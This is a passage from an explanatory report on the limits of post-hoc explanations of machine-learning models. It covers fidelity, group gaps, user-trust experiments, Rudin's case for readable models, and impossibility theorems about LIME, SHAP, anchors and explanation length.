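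Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point in *How do I fool you?*. If two features are always equal, a model can use one and an explanation the other, and the two will never disagree. They also show roughly how much fidelity an explanation loses by leaving out a feature that the model uses. There is always an explanation without that feature whose share of mismatches is at most

$$e + 2r + a$$

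Here $e$ is the share of mismatches for the best unrestricted explanation, and $r$ is the share for the best model that does not use the feature. The last term, $a$, is the extra error from explaining that model without the feature. If $e$, $r$ and $a$ are 2, 1 and 1 per cent, an explanation that omits race can still have a fidelity of at least 95 per cent. The value of $r$ is small whenever the other features predict race well.

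### What makes people trust a model

To test how such explanations affect trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. The students marked which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They objected most to race and gender, and favoured earlier jail terms and missed court dates most. The researchers then chose a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

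Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, assigned at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
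| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations match the model almost equally well, so fidelity cannot account for the difference. Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a rise from about one in ten to seven in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation did not mention race or gender still trusted the model.

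The other six students could explore the model with MUSE, for example by asking for regions defined by race, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense. In the lending example, a regulator who asked for regions defined by race would learn that the model rejects all Black applicants. She would get the same answer if the model used only postcodes, so she would discover the unequal treatment but not its cause. She would also have to think of asking about race.

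Dishonest providers can manipulate many explanation tools, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*.

Accurate information can also create unjustified trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7 per cent of candidates, whereas predicting a pass for everybody would have been right for 94.8 per cent. Some participants saw little more than a candidate's profile and the prediction, others also saw accuracy figures, and a third group saw further facts about the candidate and similar candidates.

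People who saw everything agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the rest. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the rest. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only those two features.

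Explanations that clearly show which features matter can lower people's trust in a biased model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of studies with 818 non-experts, using displays from five tools, including LIME, SHAP and anchors. The better people understood a biased model, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted it. The researchers then redesigned the displays and confirmed that clearer ones caused this drop in trust. But they could also raise trust by making the bias less noticeable, without changing the model. A developer therefore cannot judge an explanation by how much trust it produces.

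### A high average can hide a badly served group

Suppose an explanation of a hospital's model has a fidelity of 98 per cent for nine tenths of the patients and 60 per cent for the rest. The average looks excellent:

$$0.9 \times 98 + 0.1 \times 60 = 94.2$$

For one patient in ten, however, the explanation predicts a yes-or-no label little better than a coin toss.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average. With $F$ for the overall fidelity and $F_j$ for the fidelity in group $j$, the shortfall is

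$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

In the hospital example it is 34.2 percentage points. For neural networks trained on four sets of records, the researchers found these shortfalls:

| What the network predicts | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
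| Re-offending | race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Large gaps in fidelity are therefore possible but far from universal, and the group with lower fidelity is not always the minority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that this group made up about two thirds of the people.

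SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its values always add up to the model's output. When the researchers limited explanations to fewer features, SHAP showed gaps too, and LIME's gaps grew. This is a problem because people prefer short explanations. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which also compared how stable and consistent explanations were, listed SHAP among the methods more likely to show differences between groups.

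An explanation can have equal fidelity for two groups and still misstate how unequally the model treats them. A common measure of unfairness is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outputs. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation changes this difference by exactly the gap between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions within a group cancel. Suppose a lender's model accepts 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. An explanation is wrong for 5 per cent of each group, and its errors show accepted men as rejected and rejected women as accepted. It therefore shows acceptance rates of 65 per cent for men and 55 per cent for women. Its fidelity is 95 per cent for both groups, but it shows a gap of 10 percentage points when the model's gap is 20.

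Retraining LIME with more weight on its errors narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. The simplest precaution is to report fidelity separately for each group or region, along with the number of people in it.

More recent work has also found group differences in faithfulness. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) applied six feature attribution methods to five fairly small language models. Many of the test sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed or masked the words that an explanation ranked as important and checked how much the output changed. Every method showed statistically significant gender differences on some tests, even when the models had trained only on balanced sentences. However, the main datasets had more than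 1,600 sentences for each gender, and with samples that large even a small difference can be statistically significant.

An explanation program can give some groups worse explanations than others even if it has no data on who belongs to them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations written by language models and traced the gaps in faithfulness between groups to particular feature values. The language models made the same errors for everyone with those values, but the values were more common in some groups. For example, if a program often misdescribed applicants with no credit history, young people would get worse explanations even if the program's input didn't include their age.

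### Do explanations help people predict a model or catch its errors?

The MUSE user studies tested whether people could read the rules, but not whether they could then use them to predict the network's outputs. Simulatability is the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes one version of the test, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input.

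Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a language model's explanations help people predict its answers to related questions. A participant might see how a model had answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer for a sports car. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, even though such explanations are often unfaithful. Practice may account for some of the gain, because people saw the explanations only in the second phase. When other language models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's score by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can make their predictions without relying on the explanations, which makes them a poor substitute for people in such tests.

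Catching a model's errors is a different skill from predicting its outputs, because someone can predict the outputs perfectly without knowing that they are wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a readable model of bike rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases, with feedback on the true numbers, and then made predictions for new cases.

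The participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. In 33 per cent of questions, they also correctly picked the range of a feature where the model was badly wrong, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. This is encouraging for using explanations to find weak regions, but two thirds of the answers were still wrong. Every participant saw the explanations, so we cannot tell how much they helped and how much was due to feedback or common sense, such as knowing that strong wind puts cyclists off.

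Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the model had got wrong. The researchers conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures, converted here into acceptance rates, give a milder picture:

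| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, so it helped them tell the two apart. Arguments on both sides led to the same overall accuracy, 60 per cent, but people accepted fewer wrong answers. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance. Most worryingly, people accepted around half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

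Results vary a lot between single experiments like these, so averages over many studies are more informative. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which is 0.9 percentage points if the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 points. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. The type of explanation made no clear difference.

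Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for such weak results. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people who had AI advice with people alone and the AI alone. In most of the studies, participants never learned whether their answers were right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the true difference could be zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, it is plausible that a doctor has to see some diagnoses confirmed or refuted before she can learn when an explanation signals a problem.

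Explanations also cannot help much if they contain only what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people could work out by reading the text.

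### Rudin's argument for readable models

If explanations can mislead and seldom improve decisions much, one response is to stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read. Rudin's argument for this, published in its final form in 2019, has five premises:

1. If a readable explanation matched a model on every possible input, people could use the explanation instead of the model.
2. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
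3. A reader usually cannot tell whether the case in front of her is one of them.
4. In decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment, a wrong reason can do serious harm.
5. For most such decisions, developers can build a readable model that is about as accurate as a black box.

Rudin concludes that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

The postcode rule shows why the argument must refer to every possible input. The rule matched the model for every applicant in the records, but a lender who replaced the model with it would treat people differently once they moved. Separate fidelity figures for each region would give the reader some idea of when to be careful, but they cannot show whether an explanation matches the model for a particular person. A patient in a region with 90 per cent fidelity may still be among the 10 per cent for whom it does not.

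*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) points out that someone who challenges a decision by disputing its LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. A lender can reply to a rejected applicant that the explanation was wrong and the decision was right. With a readable model, the applicant can dispute the rule that led to her rejection.

### How much accuracy would readable models cost?

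Many researchers reject the premise that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Lakkaraju and Bastani, for example, write that complex models typically perform better, which makes them preferable in many situations. The evidence is mixed. Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS supports the premise. The locally additive models often performed about as well as a leading black box at predicting labels, but seldom did at predicting numbers.

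A hospital can settle this for its own patients by training both kinds of model on its records and comparing them. If the readable model were right for 90 per cent of 10,000 patients and the black box for 92 per cent, the readable one would misclassify 200 more people. Those mistakes could do serious harm, and being able to read the model would have to prevent at least as much. It might, since a doctor who can see a mistake in a model can correct for it. In the bike-rental study, people using a readable model had a lower error than the model itself.

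However, people can still misunderstand a readable model. Readability guarantees that the explanation matches the model, which rules out the kind of error that the postcode rule causes. But participants in the bike-rental study correctly answered just 48 per cent of the questions about how the model worked, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

### Images and text

Rudin's premise about accuracy is most plausible for data with named features, such as age and number of prior crimes, and weaker for images and text, which lack such features. Leonelli argues that language models have made the choice between a readable model and a black box unrealistic in many fields, because a decision tree cannot do what a language model does.

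Leonelli nevertheless agrees that explaining outputs afterwards is inadequate, and proposes dividing the work between two models. When someone applies for a benefit, a language model would extract facts such as income and residence from the application. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, would then use these facts to determine whether the applicant qualifies. Experts would design the network in advance, and an applicant could dispute any part of it.

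This is a proposal without an experiment, and Leonelli calls the step from text to variables unsolved. If the language model extracted the wrong address for the applicant, the network's inference would be correct but based on a false fact. The applicant could still find the false address in the record and challenge it, even if nobody could explain the error. Concept bottleneck models divide image tasks in a similar way. In both cases, Rudin's demand applies to the decision but not to the earlier step of reading the text or image.

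### When a partial explanation is enough

An explanation that is wrong for some inputs can still be useful if it only needs to be partly right. Günther and colleagues accept that weak explanations may do little harm when people use them to explore data or find bugs, but consider them a problem in legal and safety-critical settings. If LIME indicates that a wolf detector relies on snow, a developer can test the detector on wolves without snow, and she loses an afternoon if the explanation is wrong. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot run the lender's model, so she cannot check the reason she receives.

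Finding a fault also requires less evidence than ruling one out. If the lender's model accepts a white applicant and rejects a Black one whose other details are identical, that single pair proves that the model uses race for at least some people. A rule that omits race does not prove that the model never uses it, however high the rule's fidelity. To decide whether to deploy a model, the law students needed to know that it did not use race, and the explanations they saw could not establish that.

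## What can no explanation drawn from inputs and outputs guarantee?

Researchers have proved limits that hold for whole families of explanations, however carefully someone computes them, so a better explanation program would not necessarily give the law students the assurance they needed. Each proof rests on assumptions, some of which are easier to avoid than others.

### Explanations that rule nothing out

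Günther and colleagues start from a modest requirement: an explanation of one output should narrow down what the model could do on other inputs. They describe a reader's background knowledge as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the black box $f$ might be, such as all decision trees. Once she has seen the output for a patient $x_0$, the remaining candidates are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

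Once she has also seen the explanation $\mathcal{E}$, they are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

We then draw some other patients at random and list every combination of outputs that the candidates could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing patients for whom $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer combinations than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Otherwise it is uninformative, because every combination that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

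Suppose a model has one feature, the dose of a drug. At a dose of 1 the output is 3, and the explanation is the slope at that point, which is also 3. If the doctor knows that the model is a straight line, the slope settles everything, and the output at a dose of 2 must be 6. If she knows only that the model is a smooth curve, she can't draw any conclusion about a dose of 2, or even 1.01. The model might be

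$$g(x) = 3 + \frac{1}{1000}\sin\big(3000(x-1)\big)$$

This curve also has an output of 3 and a slope of 3 at a dose of 1, but its output always stays between 2.999 and 3.001.

The general proof uses the same trick. Every patient on a finite list of other patients lies some distance from $x_0$. We can therefore adjust any candidate model only very close to $x_0$, giving it the required slope there without changing its output for anyone on the list. So knowing the slope at $x_0$ doesn't rule out any combination of outputs for these patients.

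Limiting the slope does not help, because the slope of $g$ always stays between −3 and 3. The doctor also needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of dose, then

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(x - x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2$$

With $\beta = 2$, the output at a dose of 2 must lie between 5 and 7. At a dose of 5, the range is −1 to 31, so the doctor can no longer be sure that the higher dose gives a higher output.

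Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at one input | all smooth models, even with limited slopes | models with limited slopes and curvature |
| Counterfactual | trees of any depth, all continuous models | trees of limited depth |
| SHAP values | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
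| Anchor with a precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |

A counterfactual explanation describes an input that gets a different label, such as "at 40, this 60-year-old would have been labelled healthy". Suppose the doctor knows that the model is a tree with a single split on age. The split must lie between 40 and 60, so everyone under 40 is labelled "healthy" and everyone over 60 is labelled "depression". If the tree can have any number of splits, the counterfactual shows only the label at age 40.

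If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different label, it is informative for any of these models, because every closer input must share the patient's label. In practice, the search methods used to find counterfactuals do not guarantee this.

A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that patient. If all features are continuous measurements, a random patient will almost never share an exact value. A deep tree can therefore put each patient on the list in a tiny box of her own, give her any output, and adjust the outputs elsewhere to restore the average, without changing the SHAP values of the patient being explained.

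This argument fails for features such as smoking, where many patients share a value. If there are finitely many possible inputs and all of them can occur, as with the 292 in the depression example, any explanation that rules out even one candidate model counts as informative. The definition covers only whether an explanation gives any information. Günther and colleagues leave how much it gives to later work.

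SHAP can also fail on simple models when two features always go together, like race and postcode in the segregated town. SHAP uses the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, such as Black applicants with a northern postcode. If the model's average output is known, someone can choose those outputs to produce the required SHAP values, whatever the model does for real applicants.

Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. The proofs hold for any finite number of explanations, though for anchors they hold only if the rules do not overlap.

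A developer can help by publishing a limit on the model's behaviour along with its output. For example, the depression network's score rises by at most 1 for each ten years of age. A 60-year-old who exercises and does not smoke has a score of −1, and the label "depression" requires a score above 0. A doctor can conclude from this one score and the limit that the network would label the same patient healthy at every age from 60 to 70.

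### What follows from a rule about a region?

An anchor is a rule about a region, like those in MUSE. An anchor with exactly 100 per cent precision determines the label throughout its region and is informative for trees of any depth. With continuous features, however, no finite number of test runs can prove that an anchor has this precision.

Suppose the rule "for carriers with an above-average dose, the drug helps" has a precision of 95 per cent. For any 100 patients who fit the conditions, a deep enough tree could predict that the drug helps none of them, and the rule would still have 95 per cent precision. The tree would only need to confine these exceptions to tiny boxes around the 100 patients and place the rest of the 5 per cent elsewhere in the region. The rule is therefore compatible with any combination of predictions for those patients.

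This result is less serious than it looks, because Günther and colleagues consider only what a reader can rule out with certainty. If the 100 patients are a random sample from the region, the probability that all of them are exceptions is $0.05^{100}$, which is practically zero. The researchers leave conclusions that are highly probable but not certain for future work.

A doctor who reads the rule can therefore expect it to be right for about 95 of 100 random patients from the region, but the exceptions could include everyone in a small group, such as patients with kidney disease.

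### Feature attribution and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a related result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), which Günther and colleagues cite to support their view. The result covers methods such as SHAP, whose values add up to the model's output and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, using these values to infer a model's behaviour may work no better than random guessing.

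In the drug model, for example, the dose can have the same SHAP value for a carrier and a non-carrier, even though a higher dose would improve the predicted outcome for the carrier and worsen it for the non-carrier. The doctor can tell the two cases apart by running the model again with a slightly higher dose.

### How many runs does an explanation need?

Some questions take far more than one extra run to answer. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) studies programs that switch an input's features on and off at random and record the outputs. LIME and KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating SHAP values, both work this way. The paper treats each output as a message sent over a noisy line, carrying limited information about which features matter.

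Suppose 5 of a model's 50 features matter and every set of five is equally likely. The number of bits needed to name the right set is

$$\log_2 \binom{50}{5} = \log_2 2{,}118{,}760 \approx 21$$

If each run supplies at most 0.1 bits, a program needs about 210 runs. With half as many, any program would name the wrong set at least 45 per cent of the time, according to Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the number of bits needed per run stays above what a run can supply, the probability of error approaches 100 per cent as the problem grows. They also prove that if the number needed stays below this limit, an exhaustive search finds the right set almost every time, given enough runs.

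The published proof is meant to cover programs that choose each run based on earlier results. However, it omits a term from an upper bound, and this omission is valid only if the choice of runs reveals nothing about the answer. Runs drawn at random in advance, as in LIME and KernelSHAP, meet this condition.

The number of bits per run comes from a simplified model of the output:

$$Y = \sum_j Z_j \Phi_j + \varepsilon$$

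$Z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is switched on and 0 if it is off, $\Phi_j$ is the effect of the feature, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a normal distribution. The noise stands for any real randomness and also for everything that a simple sum of effects misses, such as interactions. A run then supplies at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance of the sum}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right)$$

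bits, so the limit depends heavily on the noise:

| Variance of the sum, relative to the noise | Bits per run | Runs needed to name 5 of 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 210 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42 |
| 15 | 2 | 11 |

As the noise disappears, the number of bits per run grows without limit and the theorem no longer sets a minimum. Most models that classify patients have no noise, since they always give the same output for the same input. If such a model added up the effects of its 50 features, a program could find the five relevant ones in 51 runs, one with everything switched on and one with each feature switched off. The figure of 210 therefore applies to a model whose interactions are strong enough to obscure the separate effects, and a list of five features would describe such a model poorly anyway.

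In a simulation with 12 features, two of them relevant, an exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of runs. Regression methods like those in LIME and KernelSHAP needed more runs. When the researchers replaced the noise with interactions, the regression methods kept making mistakes even when the interactions were fairly weak.

The theory also gives a reason to explain images in large patches. Naming 5 patches out of 500 takes 38 bits, compared with 21 bits for 5 out of 50. In a test with an artificial model that measured the brightness of a face, 800 runs were enough to locate the face among about 60 patches, but not among roughly 10,000 pixels.

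### A complete explanation of a complex task is long

With unlimited runs, one could in principle learn everything about a model's behaviour, but the description might be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The task is complex.
- The model performs well.
- The explanation is short enough for a person to understand.
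- The explanation is completely faithful.

An explanation is "completely faithful" in their sense if a computer could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. In this report's terms, such an explanation has perfect fidelity on every input.

They measure complexity by $C(y \mid x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the right answer $y$ from the input $x$. They measure performance by the model's surprise at the right answer, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, where $Q$ is the probability the model gives it. A probability of 1 in 1,024 is a surprise of 10 bits. For an explanation that is $\ell$ bits long, the theorem is

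$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

In words, the average surprise plus the average explanation length, with a small correction, must be at least the average complexity of the right answers. The constant $c$ depends on the programming language and the fixed rules for interpreting explanations, but not on the model.

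The proof turns the explanation into a program. A computer can calculate the model's probabilities from the explanation and use them to build a code that gives likely answers short codewords. The right answer's codeword is only a few bits longer than −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. Together, the explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder form a program that prints the right answer, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that does so.

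For example, if the shortest program for an answer has 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 10 bits, a complete explanation of the model's behaviour on that question needs about 9,960 bits, ignoring $c$. That is about 1,400 characters, or less than a page, for one question. If we treat a list of a million unrelated questions like this as a single input, the explanation needs about 10 billion bits.

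A model's weights are a complete explanation in this sense. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, and that a person reading English non-stop reads about 4 billion bits a year. Reading the weights at that rate would take about 14 years.

The theorem sets no useful minimum length for an explanation of one patient's depression label, because a very short program can print "depression". The minimum can be larger for a list of patients. Suppose the shortest program that gives 10,000 patients' diagnoses from their records is 6,000 bits long, and the model's total surprisal on those diagnoses is 4,000 bits. Again ignoring $c$, a complete explanation must then be at least 1,980 bits long, or about 280 characters. A doctor could read that in half a minute, so the theorem does not conflict with Rudin's case for readable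 models in such tasks.

Nobody can calculate $C$ for a real task. Suzuki and Wang think it is large for language and images, partly because programs could not produce good text before large language models. This is a reasonable inference but not part of the proof. A short explanation may also be hard to understand, since the theorem does not account for how long it takes to work out what the explanation implies.

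This limit holds even with access to a model's internals, because the same inequality applies if researchers count the internal states as part of the output. The inequality still allows explanations that are incomplete or that cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for some purpose. Suzuki and Wang do not calculate how much shorter an explanation can be if it is right for, say, 95 per cent of inputs.

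### Short explanations can be hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values determine the label regardless of the other features. The depression network labels a 60-year-old smoker who exercises "depression", and would give the same label if the person didn't exercise, so age and smoking together are a sufficient reason, though neither is enough alone.

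With three features, a program can check all eight sets, but with 50 features there are more than $10^{15}$ sets. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network (recounted in Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*).

A weaker requirement would accept a set of features that preserves the label in, say, 90 per cent of cases, provided that removing any of them would bring the share below that figure. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding such a set for a neural network remains NP-hard if the explanation concerns one patient, but that a program can do it in a reasonable time if the explanation concerns the average over a whole table of patients.

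Adding a feature can make an explanation of one patient worse, as the MUSE example shows. The network labels seven of the ten patients "depression", including patient 4, who exercises. If we know nothing about a patient, the chance that she has this label is 70 per cent. If we know only that she exercises, it falls to 40 per cent, because just two of the five patients who exercise have the label. A program that removes features one at a time may therefore stop too early, because removing one feature can lower the figure below 90 per cent even when removing two would raise it again.

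Averaged over all ten patients, the figure rises from 58 to 76 per cent when exercise becomes known. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when a feature is added. So a program can start with all the features and keep removing the one that matters least until any further removal would take the average below 90 per cent. For 50 features, it checks at most 1,275 sets.

The fast method works for any table, so a hospital could apply it to the patients in one region of input space. If the table had enough people of every age, the method would find that exercise alone determines the depression network's label for patients aged 50 or younger. Its guarantee covers the average over the table, so a set of inputs that works for 90 per cent of cases overall may fail for some patients.

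NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real models may be easier. It also does not rule out finding a useful explanation that is longer than necessary.

### What random tests can guarantee

A hospital can measure how well a rule describes a model in one region without knowing anything about the model's complexity. It draws random patients from the region, runs the model on them and counts how often the rule gives the same label. Let $p$ be the rule's true fidelity in the region and $\hat{p}$ its fidelity in a sample of $n$ patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory,

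$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, we set $t = 0.05$ and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 738$$

A sample of 738 patients is enough whether the model has three features or three billion weights, and whatever the size of the region. Narrowing the margin to 1 point requires 18,445 patients.

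If the rule never fails in a sample of 3,000 cases, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. With a true failure rate of $q$, the probability of no failures in 3,000 cases is $(1-q)^{3000}$, which is just under 5 per cent for $q = 0.1$ per cent.

These figures assume that the hospital chose the rule before it drew the sample. If it tests 20 rules and wants 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, it needs 1,337 cases for each. If a program has picked a rule from two million candidates using the same cases, 3,640 cases that fit the rule's conditions are enough. The number of cases needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

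The guarantee holds only for the mix of patients in the sample. Suppose a rule fails for everyone with a rare illness and for nobody else. Its fidelity is 98 per cent in a clinic where 2 per cent of patients have the illness, but 70 per cent in a specialist clinic where 30 per cent have it. If no kind of patient is more than ten times as common in the new clinic as in the old one, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 per cent.

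Random tests offer no protection against someone who deliberately looks for failures. Suppose a lender's model accepts anyone whose stated income ends in a secret sequence of digits, which one applicant in a million has by chance. A test of 3,000 random applicants has a 0.3 per cent chance of including such an applicant, while a person who knows the digits can get a loan every time.

The choice of sample also determines which question a test can answer. Sampling more residents of the segregated town cannot show whether the model uses race or postcode. If a regulator instead assigns each test applicant a postcode by tossing a coin, the postcode rule will give a different answer from the model about half the time. The chance that the rule matches the model in all of ten such tests is 1 in 1,024.

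### Do the proofs apply to trained networks?

One could object that these theorems concern models nobody would train. The curve $g$ has 3,000 tiny waves for every six or so units of dose, and no hospital's data would lead a network to learn such a shape. LIME showed that a model was using snow to recognise wolves, which suggests the explanations can work well enough on real networks.

The objection is strongest against the results of Günther and colleagues and the hardness proofs, because both depend on what the worst model in a class could do. A network with a fixed number of units can't have arbitrarily many bends, so its class is never unrestricted. But a limit helps only if the reader knows it and it is tight enough. Even 20 ReLU units can produce a function of one input variable with 1,024 linear pieces, and a large network can produce far more.

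Some evidence also suggests that ordinary training does not make networks smooth enough. Günther and colleagues cite earlier findings that the slopes of ordinary image networks are often noisy and make little sense to people, while those of networks trained to withstand small changes to the image are often readable. The theorem about slopes would lead one to expect this, but the researchers have not yet studied the connection closely.

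Some failures occur even with ordinary models. The drug model is a single multiplication, and its SHAP values still cannot show whether a higher dose would help.

The objection does not affect the theorem of Suzuki and Wang, which holds for every model, not only the worst one. The theorem's weak point is that the complexity of real tasks has not been measured. The objection also does not affect the result of Karakaya and Ercetin, who average over all possible sets of relevant features. Critics of that result should ask whether interactions in a real model behave like random noise.

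A vendor that believes its model is simple can support the claim by publishing a limit on how fast the score changes, as in the example of the 60-year-old. Without one, a hospital would be relying on an assumption about the network that it could have tested on 738 of its own patients.
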